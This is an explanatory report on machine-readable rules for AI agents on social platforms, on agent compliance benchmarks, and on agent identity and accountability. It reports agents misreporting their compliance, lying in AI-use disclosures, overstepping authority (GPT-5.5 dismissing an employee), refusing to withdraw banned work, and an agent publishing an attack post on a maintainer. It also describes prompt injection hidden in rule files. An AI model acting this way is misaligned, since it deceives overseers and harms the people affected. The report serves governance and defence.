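Several other files have similar names but different purposes. The IETF's AI Preferences project deals with what software may do with content after fetching it. According to the charter on its *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group is to produce a shared vocabulary and ways to attach preferences to content, including through robots.txt.

Progress has been slow. According to slides for an IETF meeting, the group's final call for agreement failed, and the group moved its target from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to IETF minutes.

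*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August, defines only two uses, training AI models and search. A site that allows training but refuses search would write "train-ai=y, search=n". If statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. The draft has no terms for posting, voting or sending messages, and recipients decide whether to follow a preference. It states that its contents don't reflect consensus in the group. According to the IETF, the companion draft on attaching preferences to content had expired by July, although the August draft cites a newer version.

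The other IETF documents are individual drafts. Anyone can submit one, and it carries no endorsement from the organisation.

Cardillo (2026), in *AGENTS.TXT*, proposes a list of what agents can do on a site instead of what they can't. The forum could offer posting like this:

```
Capability: create-post
Endpoint: https://forum.example/api/posts
Method: POST
Protocol: REST
Auth: api-key
Rate-Limit: 10/hour
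```

This draft handles the API route, which agent-permissions.json neglects. The forum would leave voting off the list, and it could give a named agent a higher limit in a separate block. To get that limit, an agent identifies itself with a self-declared name, the same kind that impostors used at Duke. The draft sensibly requires servers to enforce every limit themselves.

But it has no field for a person's approval, so R5 would have to go into the description. Adding such a field later would be risky, because software that follows the draft ignores fields it doesn't recognise. An older agent would ignore the new field and post without approval.

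Other proposals use the same name. Cardillo cites an earlier draft called "AGENTS.TXT", now expired, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file at the same address with a different layout and separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers. The paper claims that its file is "not an honor system", because the server can apply the rule that matches the purpose an agent declares. This works only if the declaration is true. The sample file has a section that refuses access to a "malicious-bot", but a malicious bot is unlikely to identify itself that way.

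In *IntentWeb AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026), a site tells agents how much harm each of its functions could do by rating it as low, medium, high or critical risk. Reading public information is low risk, submitting data is medium, and payments are critical. High and critical actions need explicit confirmation. A forum post would probably count as medium, so the forum would have to add its own confirmation requirement for health posts. The draft does say that consent must cover a specific use of a function and must not become permanent authorisation. R5 needs this reading of consent, which ODRL's duties leave uncertain. The draft again leaves enforcement to the server.

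OpenTerms comes from outside the standards bodies. Its announcement, *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents*, describes a file called openterms.json that covers reading, scraping, API calls, purchases and AI training. The announcement reports that software reading the terms of service of 400 companies got the permissions for scraping, API access and training right only 50% of the time. If accurate, this is a good argument for structured files, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenTerms measured it.

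| Format | What a site can state | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent-permissions.json | What agents may click, type and submit | An independent group's work in progress |
| AI Preferences | Whether software may use content for training or search | IETF working-group draft, August 2026, without consensus |
| agents.txt (Cardillo) | Which functions agents may call, and how often | Individual draft, expires 14 December 2026 |
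| AgentManifest | What agents can do, at what risk and with whose consent | Individual experimental draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| OpenTerms | Whether agents may read, scrape, buy, train or use an API | Its makers' own protocol |

There is little evidence that sites have adopted these formats. OpenTerms has a public registry of 511 services, but its makers describe it as "seeded", which suggests that they filled in the entries themselves. The repository for agent-permissions.json has only nine recorded changes and no releases. Neither the agents.txt draft nor the AgentManifest draft names a social platform that uses it. A developer choosing a format now would mostly be guessing which one other people will support.

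### What social platforms already expose

Software can fetch a Mastodon server's rules from "/api/v1/instance/rules", as a list in which each rule has an identifier and a sentence of text. Newer versions of the software can add a longer explanation, called a hint, and translations, according to Mastodon's documentation. If the example forum ran on Mastodon, R2 could look like this:

```
{
  "id": "2",
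  "text": "Agents may post at most 10 times an hour.",
  "hint": "Replies count as posts. The limit covers any sixty minutes and all of an operator's accounts together."
}
```

This is less precise than a resource rule, and ordinary software couldn't enforce it. But an LLM agent could read it, and the hint settles three questions that the forum's original wording left open. It also covers the operator with 1,000 agents, whom agent-permissions.json can address only through a guideline. Administrators can write clearer rules for agents today without waiting for anyone to agree on a format, and an agent's developer can fetch them the same way from every up-to-date server.

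Reddit's API similarly provides each community's rules as short titles with longer descriptions. But an agent can't rely on the API to learn what a community allows if Reddit hasn't approved its developer.

In March 2025, Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, proposed collecting preferences from users instead of site owners. The proposal covers four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bridging to other networks, bulk datasets and public archives. According to the Fediverse Report, a user's choices would apply to the whole account and to every app on the protocol. The default would be "undefined", and each project would decide whether that permits reuse. Bluesky compared the mechanism to robots.txt and acknowledged that it "is not legally enforceable", as quoted in *Bluesky proposes new privacy settings for its users* (2025).

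The developer ngerakines considers the four categories too coarse. Someone may be happy for an AI system to look up a post when answering a question but object to a company training a model on it, and the proposal puts both uses under generative AI. Finer categories would express people's wishes better but give them more settings to understand. The proposal also doesn't cover contact from agents, so members couldn't use it to refuse automated replies.

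### Why would an agent's developer comply?

All these files depend on agents' cooperation. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* argues that they are still useful, because the main problem on most of the web is ambiguity rather than malice. Many sites now block anything that looks automated because they can't tell helpful agents from harmful ones. With a manifest, they could instead allow agents that follow the published rules and concentrate on blocking the rest.

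According to the paper, developers are likely to comply partly out of self-interest, because compliant agents should run into fewer blocks and anti-bot puzzles. Defaults should also matter, because most developers build agents with a few common software frameworks. If these frameworks checked manifests automatically, developers would have to switch the check off deliberately, and a company that did so would risk damage to its reputation and possibly legal trouble.

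The argument about defaults is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on every developer weighing the costs and benefits. The argument about fewer blocks is incomplete because a server receives an agent's requests but can't detect whether the agent read the manifest, so it can reward compliance only if it can recognise the agent on its next visit. Signed requests, which let an agent prove who sent them, could help the server recognise it.

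The comparison with robots.txt is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. The paper says that the major crawling organisations, particularly search engines, have consistently followed the rules, but the Duke data are more mixed, as Applebot shows, and average compliance fell as the rules became more restrictive. A marketing agent that earns money from every post also has more to lose by obeying R2 than a crawler has by obeying a 30-second delay.

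Site owners also need a reason to publish a manifest, and social platforms may have less reason than other sites. The paper is mainly aimed at sites that provide information or services, such as shops, booking systems and government portals. A shop still makes a sale if an agent places the order. But a site funded by advertising, as many social platforms are, earns money when people look at its pages, so even an agent that follows all its rules can reduce its revenue by reading them on a person's behalf. The paper acknowledges that such sites may prefer to charge agents for access.

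Most large social platforms depend on advertising. They could still publish a manifest that allowed very little, at almost no cost, but it would restrain only compliant agents. X and Reddit have instead put their effort into API approval, which lets them refuse an operator in advance. A volunteer-run forum or Mastodon server has no advertising revenue to protect and usually can't afford a team to review applications, so it has more to gain from a file that compliant agents can read.

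## How does an agent work out what it may do, and does it comply?

Suppose the example forum has published its five rules in a form that agents can read, and a developer wants their agent to follow them. The agent still has to find the rules in time, apply them to its user's request, and follow them even when they hinder the task. Tests published in 2026 show that agents often fail at each of these steps.

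### From a request to an action

A careful agent could go through six steps before it acts on an unfamiliar platform:

1. Find the rules. They may be in a manifest, in the platform's API or on pages written for people, and a community may add its own.
2. Check their source and date. A page that the forum's owners control counts, but a member's post claiming to state the rules doesn't.
3. Split the request into separate actions, match each one to the rules, and collect the facts the rules depend on.
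4. Resolve conflicts by whatever order of priority the policy gives. If it gives none, follow the stricter rule until a person decides.
5. Act if the rules allow it, ask if a person can supply a missing fact or approval, and otherwise refuse and tell the user.
6. Record which rules applied, what the facts were and who approved what.

Open-source software projects provide good evidence on the first step, because many now have rules for AI contributors. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) identifies 281 such policies across the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Some are in dedicated files, others in contribution guidelines or in files of instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md.

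In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents real problems to fix in projects with rules about AI contributions. The agents' software loads AGENTS.md automatically, but in 347 runs where the relevant rule was in another file, the agents opened that file only 12 times. Of the 248 violations, 242 occurred in runs where the agent had not opened the file. An agent's software should therefore fetch a forum's rules when the agent arrives, because the model probably won't look for them.

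The second step requires an agent to know who may amend the rules and when they last did so, so picking the newest document is not enough. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by a company handbook. Two of its tasks include an outdated copy of the handbook, and in others a message from the handbook's author validly changes it.

The third step needs accurate records. According to *LedgerAgent* (2026), many agent designs leave the language model to reconstruct the current state of a task from the transcript, which is unreliable when a later action depends on exact records. R2 depends on an exact count of posts, so software should keep that count or get it from the forum's server.

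Software should also keep the record in step six. Nearly every failed run that Panavas and colleagues read ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that was one day too old. It had never opened the laboratory file, yet it reported working "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

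### The clinic's announcement

A user asks an agent to announce a clinic's vaccination day in the forum's health community and to send the same announcement privately to the community's members. The agent carries the bot label and has posted nine times in the past hour. It splits the request into one public post and a private message to each member:

| Rule | What the agent checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
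| R2: at most 10 posts an hour | It has posted 9 times in the past sixty minutes | One more post is allowed |
| R5: a person approves health posts | Nobody has seen the text yet | Ask for approval |
| R3: no private messages, except to moderators | Almost none of the recipients are moderators | Refuse |

The user's request doesn't count as approval under R5, because the user hasn't read the text. A wrong date or a mistake about who is eligible could send people to the clinic for nothing. The agent should show the user a draft. R5 doesn't specify who has to approve, so the agent should also send the draft to a moderator, which R3 allows.

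Approval may take a while, so the agent has to count its posts again once it has been approved. Some of the nine earlier posts may be more than an hour old by then, or the agent may have used its last remaining post on something else. If the announcement would be its tenth post in the past hour, and replies count as posts, the agent might do better to delay it, because after posting it couldn't answer a question about opening times until an earlier post was more than an hour old.

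R3 rules out the private messages, however useful they would be. The exception for moderators is presumably there so that agents can raise problems, not so that they can send announcements to members who are moderators, even though a literal reading would allow that. The agent can ask a moderator to pin the announcement to the top of the community. The user could also write to members personally, if the forum's rules for people allow it. Opening a second account or getting another agent to send the messages would defeat the purpose of the rule.

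The record might look like this:

```
14:00  Fetched rules from the forum's own address (updated 1 October)
14:01  R2: 9 posts in the past 60 minutes
14:01  R3: refused private messages to members, told the user
14:02  R5: sent draft to the user and a moderator
14:35  R5: the user and the moderator approved the text
14:35  R2: 6 posts in the past 60 minutes
14:35  Posted the announcement
```

### When obeying costs the agent its goal

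The user wants people to come to the clinic, and R3 makes that harder. In Kampik and colleagues' terms, a norm-unaware agent would send the messages unless the server stopped it, while a norm-aware agent would first weigh its goal against the penalty and the chance of enforcement.

A simple way to do this is to compare the gain from breaking the rule with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the messages are worth 10 points to the agent and a ban is a penalty of 50. If the chance of a ban is 10%, the expected penalty is 5 points and the agent sends the messages. If the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is 15 points and it doesn't.

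This makes enforcement important, but it also gives an operator with plenty of spare accounts little reason to obey, since losing one hardly matters. A responsible developer would instead treat R3 as binding, whatever the gain from breaking it.

A value-aware agent can also reason about what the rule is for. It might conclude that R3 protects members from unwanted contact, and suggest an exception for members who have asked for news from the clinic. Kampik and colleagues describe two ways to suggest a change. The agent can tell the rule-makers what it wants to do and let them draft the norm, or it can propose a new norm itself, which is harder. The agent should obey R3 in the meantime.

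Rules can also change while an agent is carrying out a plan. If the forum cut R2's limit from ten posts an hour to five, an agent halfway through a planned series of eight would have to stop before finishing. The agent therefore needs to check the rules before each post.

LLM agents don't fit these categories neatly, because they can recognise a rule and then ignore it. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, the handbook forbids dismissing anyone without written authorisation from one of two named people. An executive who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one trial it searched for the authorisation, noted that there was none, and dismissed the employee anyway.

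I doubt the model weighed the penalty and found it too small. Panavas and colleagues suggest that models treat a handbook as one more source of information, whose influence fades as a task goes on and other requests arrive. If so, tougher penalties wouldn't help much.

### A check in the software or a rule in the prompt

A developer can build compliance into the software that carries out the agent's actions. For example, if a forum lets agents send private messages only to moderators, the messaging function can look up each recipient and refuse to send a message to anyone else, whatever the model has concluded. But if the agent also has a web browser, it could still send the message from the forum's message page, unless the browser software makes the same check.

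The check is also limited by the information it has. It can enforce R5 if it has a reliable record of which texts a person has approved, but it can't easily determine whether a post in the travel community amounts to medical advice.

The other method is to put the text of the rules in the model's instructions. This takes almost no engineering and covers rules that need judgement, such as a ban on spam, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rules.

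Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* that even the wording of a rule can greatly affect compliance. For 86 programming tasks, they added a rule at the end of each project's instructions that required the agent to put a certain comment in every function it wrote or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. A run counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

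| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, so the differences may partly reflect those sentences. They also ran the two open-weight models in different software from the Claude models, so the software or the models could explain the low scores. Still, a forum that wants agents to label themselves would do better to write "Add the bot label before posting" than "If you are an agent, add the bot label." The results also suggest an operator should test the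 forum's rules again after switching models.

The two methods work better together. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that adding a policy system to an agent raised its success rate by 15 to 37.7 percentage points on two sets of business tasks, depending on the model and the test. The system also gives the agent "playbooks" for multi-step procedures, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to blocking forbidden actions.

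A check by another language model doesn't firmly guarantee compliance. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a small model examined each action a web agent proposed and blocked those it judged to break a policy. It stopped about 72% of the violating proposals. The share of tasks the agent finished without a violation rose from 10.20% to 16.33%, a real improvement but still low. Ordinary code should enforce rules that depend on simple facts, such as R3 and R4, and models should judge the doubtful cases.

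### How often do agents comply?

In the τ-bench family of tests, an agent serves a customer played by a language model. Each task specifies the customer's identity and goal, and a database of accounts and orders (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The agent receives the company's rules in its instructions. If it breaks one, it scores zero even if the customer gets what they wanted, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). A newer version, τ²-bench, includes tasks in which the agent has to refuse (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

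High scores on these tests don't mean that an agent would cope with a new forum. All the tasks in a domain share the same few pages of rules, so a model can learn them through repeated exposure. *J-tau* (2026) also points out that the original benchmark still contains some tasks that are impossible or have no single correct outcome, and that its method of combining scores inflates some models' results.

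*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on business websites. Its 375 tasks come with 3,057 policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record. The main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any policy. Three agents built on GPT-4o, each allowed three attempts, completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% under policy. The share completed under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for those with the most.

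Those scores are now out of date. In June 2026, *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reported results for GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but small model, on part of the benchmark. The model completed 17.5% of the tasks, and 14.2% without violating a policy. On SuiteCRM, a customer-records application, it completed 20.5%, and only 5.1% without a violation, so about three-quarters of its completed tasks there involved one. Adding a library of learned skills with safety conditions raised the overall figures to 38.9% and 31.3%. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they cover only two of the three applications and a subset of the tasks.

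Panavas and colleagues' test is harder because its handbooks are 20 to 124 pages long and each of the 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook. Programs check that the agent did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. On the July 2026 leaderboard, the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. The best configuration from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%.

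Agents often failed a trial by only one criterion. Allowing one missed criterion per trial would raise Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was frequently an approval or a limit on the agent's task. In one trial, Opus 4.8 correctly looked up who had approved a $7,500 expense, then mistook the junior analyst who had incurred it for the company's financial controller. An agent could similarly misidentify who approved a post under R5. However, the example forum's rules fit on half a page, so agents should find them much easier to follow than a handbook.

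Yang and colleagues' test is the closest to the forum's situation, because a community sets the rules and the agent has to discover them. It covers 106 problems in 49 projects. The researchers also tried quoting the relevant rule in AGENTS.md and, separately, telling an agent which rule it had broken and asking it to fix its work. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents:

| What the project requires | Unaided | Rule quoted | After feedback |
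| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run certain checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a particular step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The agents were fairly willing to add something to their work but rarely abandoned the work itself. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the researchers told it about the ban and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train coding agents to finish tasks and never reward them for stopping, though they haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, an agent should check R3 before it writes two hundred private messages, because it may not discard them afterwards.

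Agents' disclosures were sometimes false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes claimed to be Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. The agent's software has a record of which model it is running, so it could fill in the disclosure. For the same reason, an operator should have software apply the label that R1 requires.

The test probably exaggerates how readily agents defy a ban. The agents worked in a sandbox and submitted nothing, so a finished fix with a description counted as a contribution, though a user might reasonably want such a fix for a private copy of the software. The samples are also small. A result of 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and only nine or ten runs per agent tested whether it would leave a step to a person. The models date from before July 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

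None of these benchmarks tests an agent that posts and sends messages under a forum's rules. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a method that automatically turns a written manual and a list of the agent's tools into tests that software can score. The method has produced 285 tests in six domains. A platform could apply it to its own rules and publish the resulting tests for developers.

### Whose instructions should prevail?

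The forum, the operator and the company that developed the model can all restrict an agent, and the person giving it a task may have preferences too. Levy and colleagues rank an organisation's policies above its user's preferences, and both above the instructions for the immediate task. If a company requires new software projects to stay private, the agent should keep a new project private even when a user wants it public.

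Their formal definition is stricter than a ranking. At each moment, the agent may take only actions that satisfy the organisation's policies, the user's preferences and the task instructions all at once. When no action satisfies all three, the ranking applies, and the agent should give up the task rather than break a policy.

This works well in a company that both deploys the agent and owns the systems it uses. On a social platform, the operator deploys the agent and somebody else owns the forum, so it is less obvious who should rank first. It makes more sense to give each party a veto over its own area, so that an action goes ahead only if nobody has ruled it out. The forum decides what may happen on the forum, the operator decides what the agent may do on its behalf, and the model's developer decides what the model may do for anyone.

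In the vaccination case, the operator wants the agent to send the private messages but the forum forbids them, so the agent doesn't send them. The operator can also veto something the forum allows. If the forum let agents repost members' stories about their health but the operator had a stricter privacy policy, the agent would not repost them.

Vetoes don't settle conflicts about what an agent must do. Suppose a forum requires every agent to name its operator, and the operator wants to stay anonymous. The agent can't post without either breaking the rule or naming the operator against their wishes, but it can leave the forum. A forum can reasonably make disclosure a condition of entry, but it has no authority to demand the name from an agent that decides not to join.

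In practice, agents often give priority to the immediate request, as GPT-5.5 did when it carried out the executive's order. The executive lacked the authority to give that order, though nobody was trying to deceive the model.

### Rules that contain hidden commands

An agent has to read a forum's rules before it can determine whether the forum is trustworthy. A hostile operator could hide commands in those rules, perhaps in text that only software can read. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read while it works.

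Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini on WASP, a test that plants such instructions in web pages. Without the library of skills, the attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time overall and 25.0% on the Reddit tasks. A larger model might resist better, and the test didn't specifically target rule files. But rules are meant to tell an agent what to do, which makes them an attractive place for an attacker to put a command.

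*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* recommends keeping a site's rules separate from the agent's task, limiting which parts of the rules can influence critical actions, and checking the rules against the operator's limits and the user's intentions. A useful principle is that a forum's rules may restrict what an agent does there but may not give it new tasks or powers. Structured rules make this easier to guarantee. If ordinary software reads a rule that an agent may not click the vote button, a false entry can at worst block a harmless click. A rule in plain English has to pass through the model, which might treat it as a command.

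The principle needs an exception for R1, because R1 requires the agent to act, by applying a label. A developer could write a short list of actions that any forum may require, such as labelling the account, naming the operator or deleting a post. The agent would refer any other demand to a person. The list would never include sharing passwords or private data, making payments or acting on another site, however official the demand looked.

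False restrictions can also do harm. A member who wanted to silence a rival's agent could post an invented rule against it, and an agent that accepted rules from anyone would obey. The agent can avoid this by accepting rules only from pages that the forum's owners control.

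## How can a platform tell which agent acted, and who answers for it?

An agent can check whether a rule comes from a forum's owners by looking at the page's web address. The forum has a harder time checking the agent, because a username and password reveal little about who or what is using them. It needs to answer three separate questions:

- Is the account automated? R1 to R5 bind only agents, so the forum can't apply them without knowing this.
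- Which agent is it? The forum needs this to recognise the agent on its next visit or behind a second account.
- Who is its operator? Somebody has to answer complaints and repair any damage.

Answering one question often leaves the others unanswered. A spam filter can show that an account is automated but not whose agent it is. A company can prove that its agent sent a message without revealing which customer requested it.

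### Labels that accounts give themselves

ActivityPub, the W3C standard that lets Mastodon servers exchange posts, has a place for a bot label. Every account has a machine-readable description, which normally gives one of five types: Person, Group, Organization, Application or Service. The last two are meant for software. An automated account might look like this, with some required fields left out:

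```
{
  "type": "Service",
  "id": "https://forum.example/users/clinic-news",
  "preferredUsername": "clinic-news",
  "summary": "Vaccination dates. Run by the Hill Street clinic."
}
```

Mastodon has a profile setting for automated accounts. When an operator turns it on, the server publishes the account with the type Service, adds a badge to the profile and sets a "bot" field to true in the API. Mastodon also treats an account from another server as a bot if its type is Service or Application. Because the label is published with the account, a server that receives a vote or a private message can check it without a language model.

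The label is coarse because a script that posts the weather and an LLM agent that argues about medicine can both be a Service. The operator's name appears only in the free-text summary, if at all, and it may be false.

A label shows that whoever controls the account chose to call it automated. This claim is usually believable because few people gain anything by posing as a bot. But readers can infer almost nothing from a missing label, for example on X and Reddit.

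### Signed requests

A program can also name itself in each request it sends to a website, in a field called the user-agent string. Anyone can copy that name, as the impostors in the Duke University study did. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group is developing a replacement that is much harder to fake. The program signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

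Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method in the group's current draft:

1. The agent's provider creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software signs parts of it, including at least the site's name or the full address of the page.
3. The request carries the signature and a "Signature-Agent" header, which tells the site where to find the public key.
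4. The site's server fetches the key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit, allow or block that web address, much as it now does with user-agent strings.

The address serves as the agent's identity, so the agent keeps its record when the provider replaces a key. An agent could write any address in the header, so the draft forbids sites from basing decisions on the address until they have matched it to the key.

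A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the site has authorised the request. They also accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. Their protocol is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

If an agent's signature covers only the site's name, someone who obtained it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Signing the full address limits reuse to requests for that address. The underlying standard also allows a signature to cover a digest of the request's contents, which would tie it to the exact text of a post. A forum that wants evidence of what an agent wrote, and not just that it visited, should ask agents to sign this digest.

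A signature may also identify a product with many users. For example, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent under the address chatgpt.com. A forum that received fifty bad posts from that agent could block it for every ChatGPT user, but would have to rely on its own user accounts to work out who was responsible.

The group's charter excludes APIs, the identity of the agent's user, reputation, and ways to detect bots that don't take part, all of which a forum has to deal with. Platforms usually give each developer an API key already, which makes the exclusion of APIs less serious.

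Sites can't yet count on the details staying the same. The IETF working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but its first version of this draft is dated 1 September.

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a file in which a provider would state its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A forum could compare the stated rate with R2 before the agent posted anything. However, these are the provider's own claims, and a signature doesn't prove that they are true.

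### Credentials that record a delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to show who gave an agent its authority. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their design uses three tokens, which are digitally signed statements:

- A user token, in which an identity provider vouches for the person.
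- An agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its properties.
- A delegation token, in which the person authorises that agent to do certain things for a certain time.

In the clinic example, the user could authorise the agent to post one announcement in the health community before Friday. The forum would check the signatures, the date and the permitted action. If the agent then tried to message a member, the forum could refuse both because the token doesn't cover private messages and because R3 forbids them. A token that did cover private messages wouldn't override R3.

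These credentials come closest to answering all three questions, but they are only as reliable as the identity provider's checks. If the provider accepts any email address, an operator can obtain a valid token under an invented name. The credentials also can't show that the agent did what the user wanted. An agent that followed a hidden command could publish an advertisement instead of the clinic's announcement, and the token would still be valid.

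Users also have to specify what they are delegating. South and colleagues suggest translating plain-English permissions into formal access rules. This would be convenient, but it risks the same translation errors as turning a forum's rules into ODRL.

### Identifiers with a record attached

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent an identifier to which other information can be attached. It distinguishes this from identity binding, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, and from certification, which supports claims about how an agent behaves. An identifier could bring all of this together by linking to, for instance, the operator's name, a test result and a list of past incidents.

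A forum that has never dealt with an agent would benefit from knowing how it behaved elsewhere. If another forum had removed the agent for sending private messages, the new forum could put it on a trial first. By design, Web Bot Auth doesn't include a way for sites to share opinions about agents.

A false report in a shared record could exclude an innocent agent from many forums at once, so its operator would need a way to challenge the report. It is also unclear how long a record should follow an agent. An operator can replace the model, instructions and memory while keeping the identifier, and the old incidents may then be of little use in predicting the agent's behaviour. Attaching the record to the operator would solve this, but it requires someone to know who the operator is.

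### Privacy and proof of personhood

Demanding identity documents from everyone would be the simplest way to make someone answerable for every account, but it would also do the most damage to privacy. A member of the health community may want to stay anonymous when asking about an HIV test, as may an employee when describing dangerous practices at work. The documents are also a target for thieves.

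South Korea tried something similar from 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, attackers stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

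A platform could identify only the operators of agents. This spares ordinary members from identity checks, but a dishonest operator can leave off the bot label and pose as an ordinary member, so the platform may still come under pressure to check everyone. Some operators, such as a dissident whose bot archives deleted government statements, also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Another reply is to let a separate organisation hold the names. The forum would see only a pseudonym, and the organisation would identify the person if a court ordered it to. This limits what the forum can leak, but people still have to trust the organisation and the courts.

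*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to reveal less. An issuer, which could be a government or a private body, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. When the person joins a forum, software on their device uses the credential to produce a pseudonym for that forum. The software also proves mathematically that the credential is valid, without showing which one it is.

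A person always gets the same pseudonym on that forum, but a different one elsewhere. Even if the issuer and several websites pooled their records, they shouldn't be able to trace the person's activity.

If the example forum required this credential from every operator, it could see that ten agents belonged to the same person and apply R2 to their combined posts. It could also ban the person permanently without learning their name, which would make new accounts much less useful for evading a sanction. The limit would be looser if the forum accepted several issuers, because a person could get a credential from each.

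Like X's selfie check, a personhood credential doesn't show who writes the posts, and its holder can lend it to a friend or sell it to a spammer. Adler and colleagues also recognise that issuers could exclude people or gain too much power, which is one reason to have several issuers. Somebody harmed by an agent may need the holder's name, which the credential is designed to conceal.

Some bot operators may want anonymity too. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. This seems well suited to bots that only read a site, but it would do little to help someone find out who is behind a defamatory post.

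### An attack with no known operator

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and claimed it would make the code faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the project, rejected it. The maintainers had reserved the task for people new to the project, and the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

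The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that attacked him by name. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculated that he felt threatened. He responded with his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later published an apology.

About a week after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They said the agent was a social experiment, and that they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it was published. The instructions they shared for the agent included having strong opinions and not backing down. If the account is true, the operator didn't plan the attack but made something like it more likely.

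The maintainers knew from the start that they were dealing with software, so a bot label would have added nothing. Not knowing the operator was costly in other ways:

- Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction, and no way to get the agent switched off except by appealing to its operator in public.
- He couldn't tell whether a person had written or ordered the post. The operator's later account is hard to verify because it came from an anonymous source.
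- If he had wanted to sue for defamation, he would first have had to ask a court to make GitHub hand over account details, which might have led only to a disposable email address.

GitHub's terms already make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions. That helps only if somebody can find the person. The other mechanisms would have helped the maintainers to different degrees:

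| Mechanism | What the maintainers could have learned |
| --- | --- |
| Signed requests | Whether later contributions came from the same source |
| Delegation credential | Who authorised the agent, and whether the authority covered blog posts |
| Agent identifier | Whether anyone had reported the agent before |
| Personhood credential | Whether a new account belonged to the same person, but not that person's name |

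A platform could avoid most of these problems without publishing anyone's name by requiring each operator to provide a working contact address, which it would keep private. It could forward complaints to that address and suspend the agent if nobody replied. This wouldn't identify an operator who lied, but Shambaugh could have asked the operator on the first day to stop the agent.

### What disclosure laws require

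California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids misleading people in California into thinking a bot is human, but only if the intent is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot doesn't break this law. It covers only public platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States and doesn't make the platforms responsible. The matplotlib agent had disclosed what it was and was selling nothing, so the law wouldn't have helped Shambaugh.

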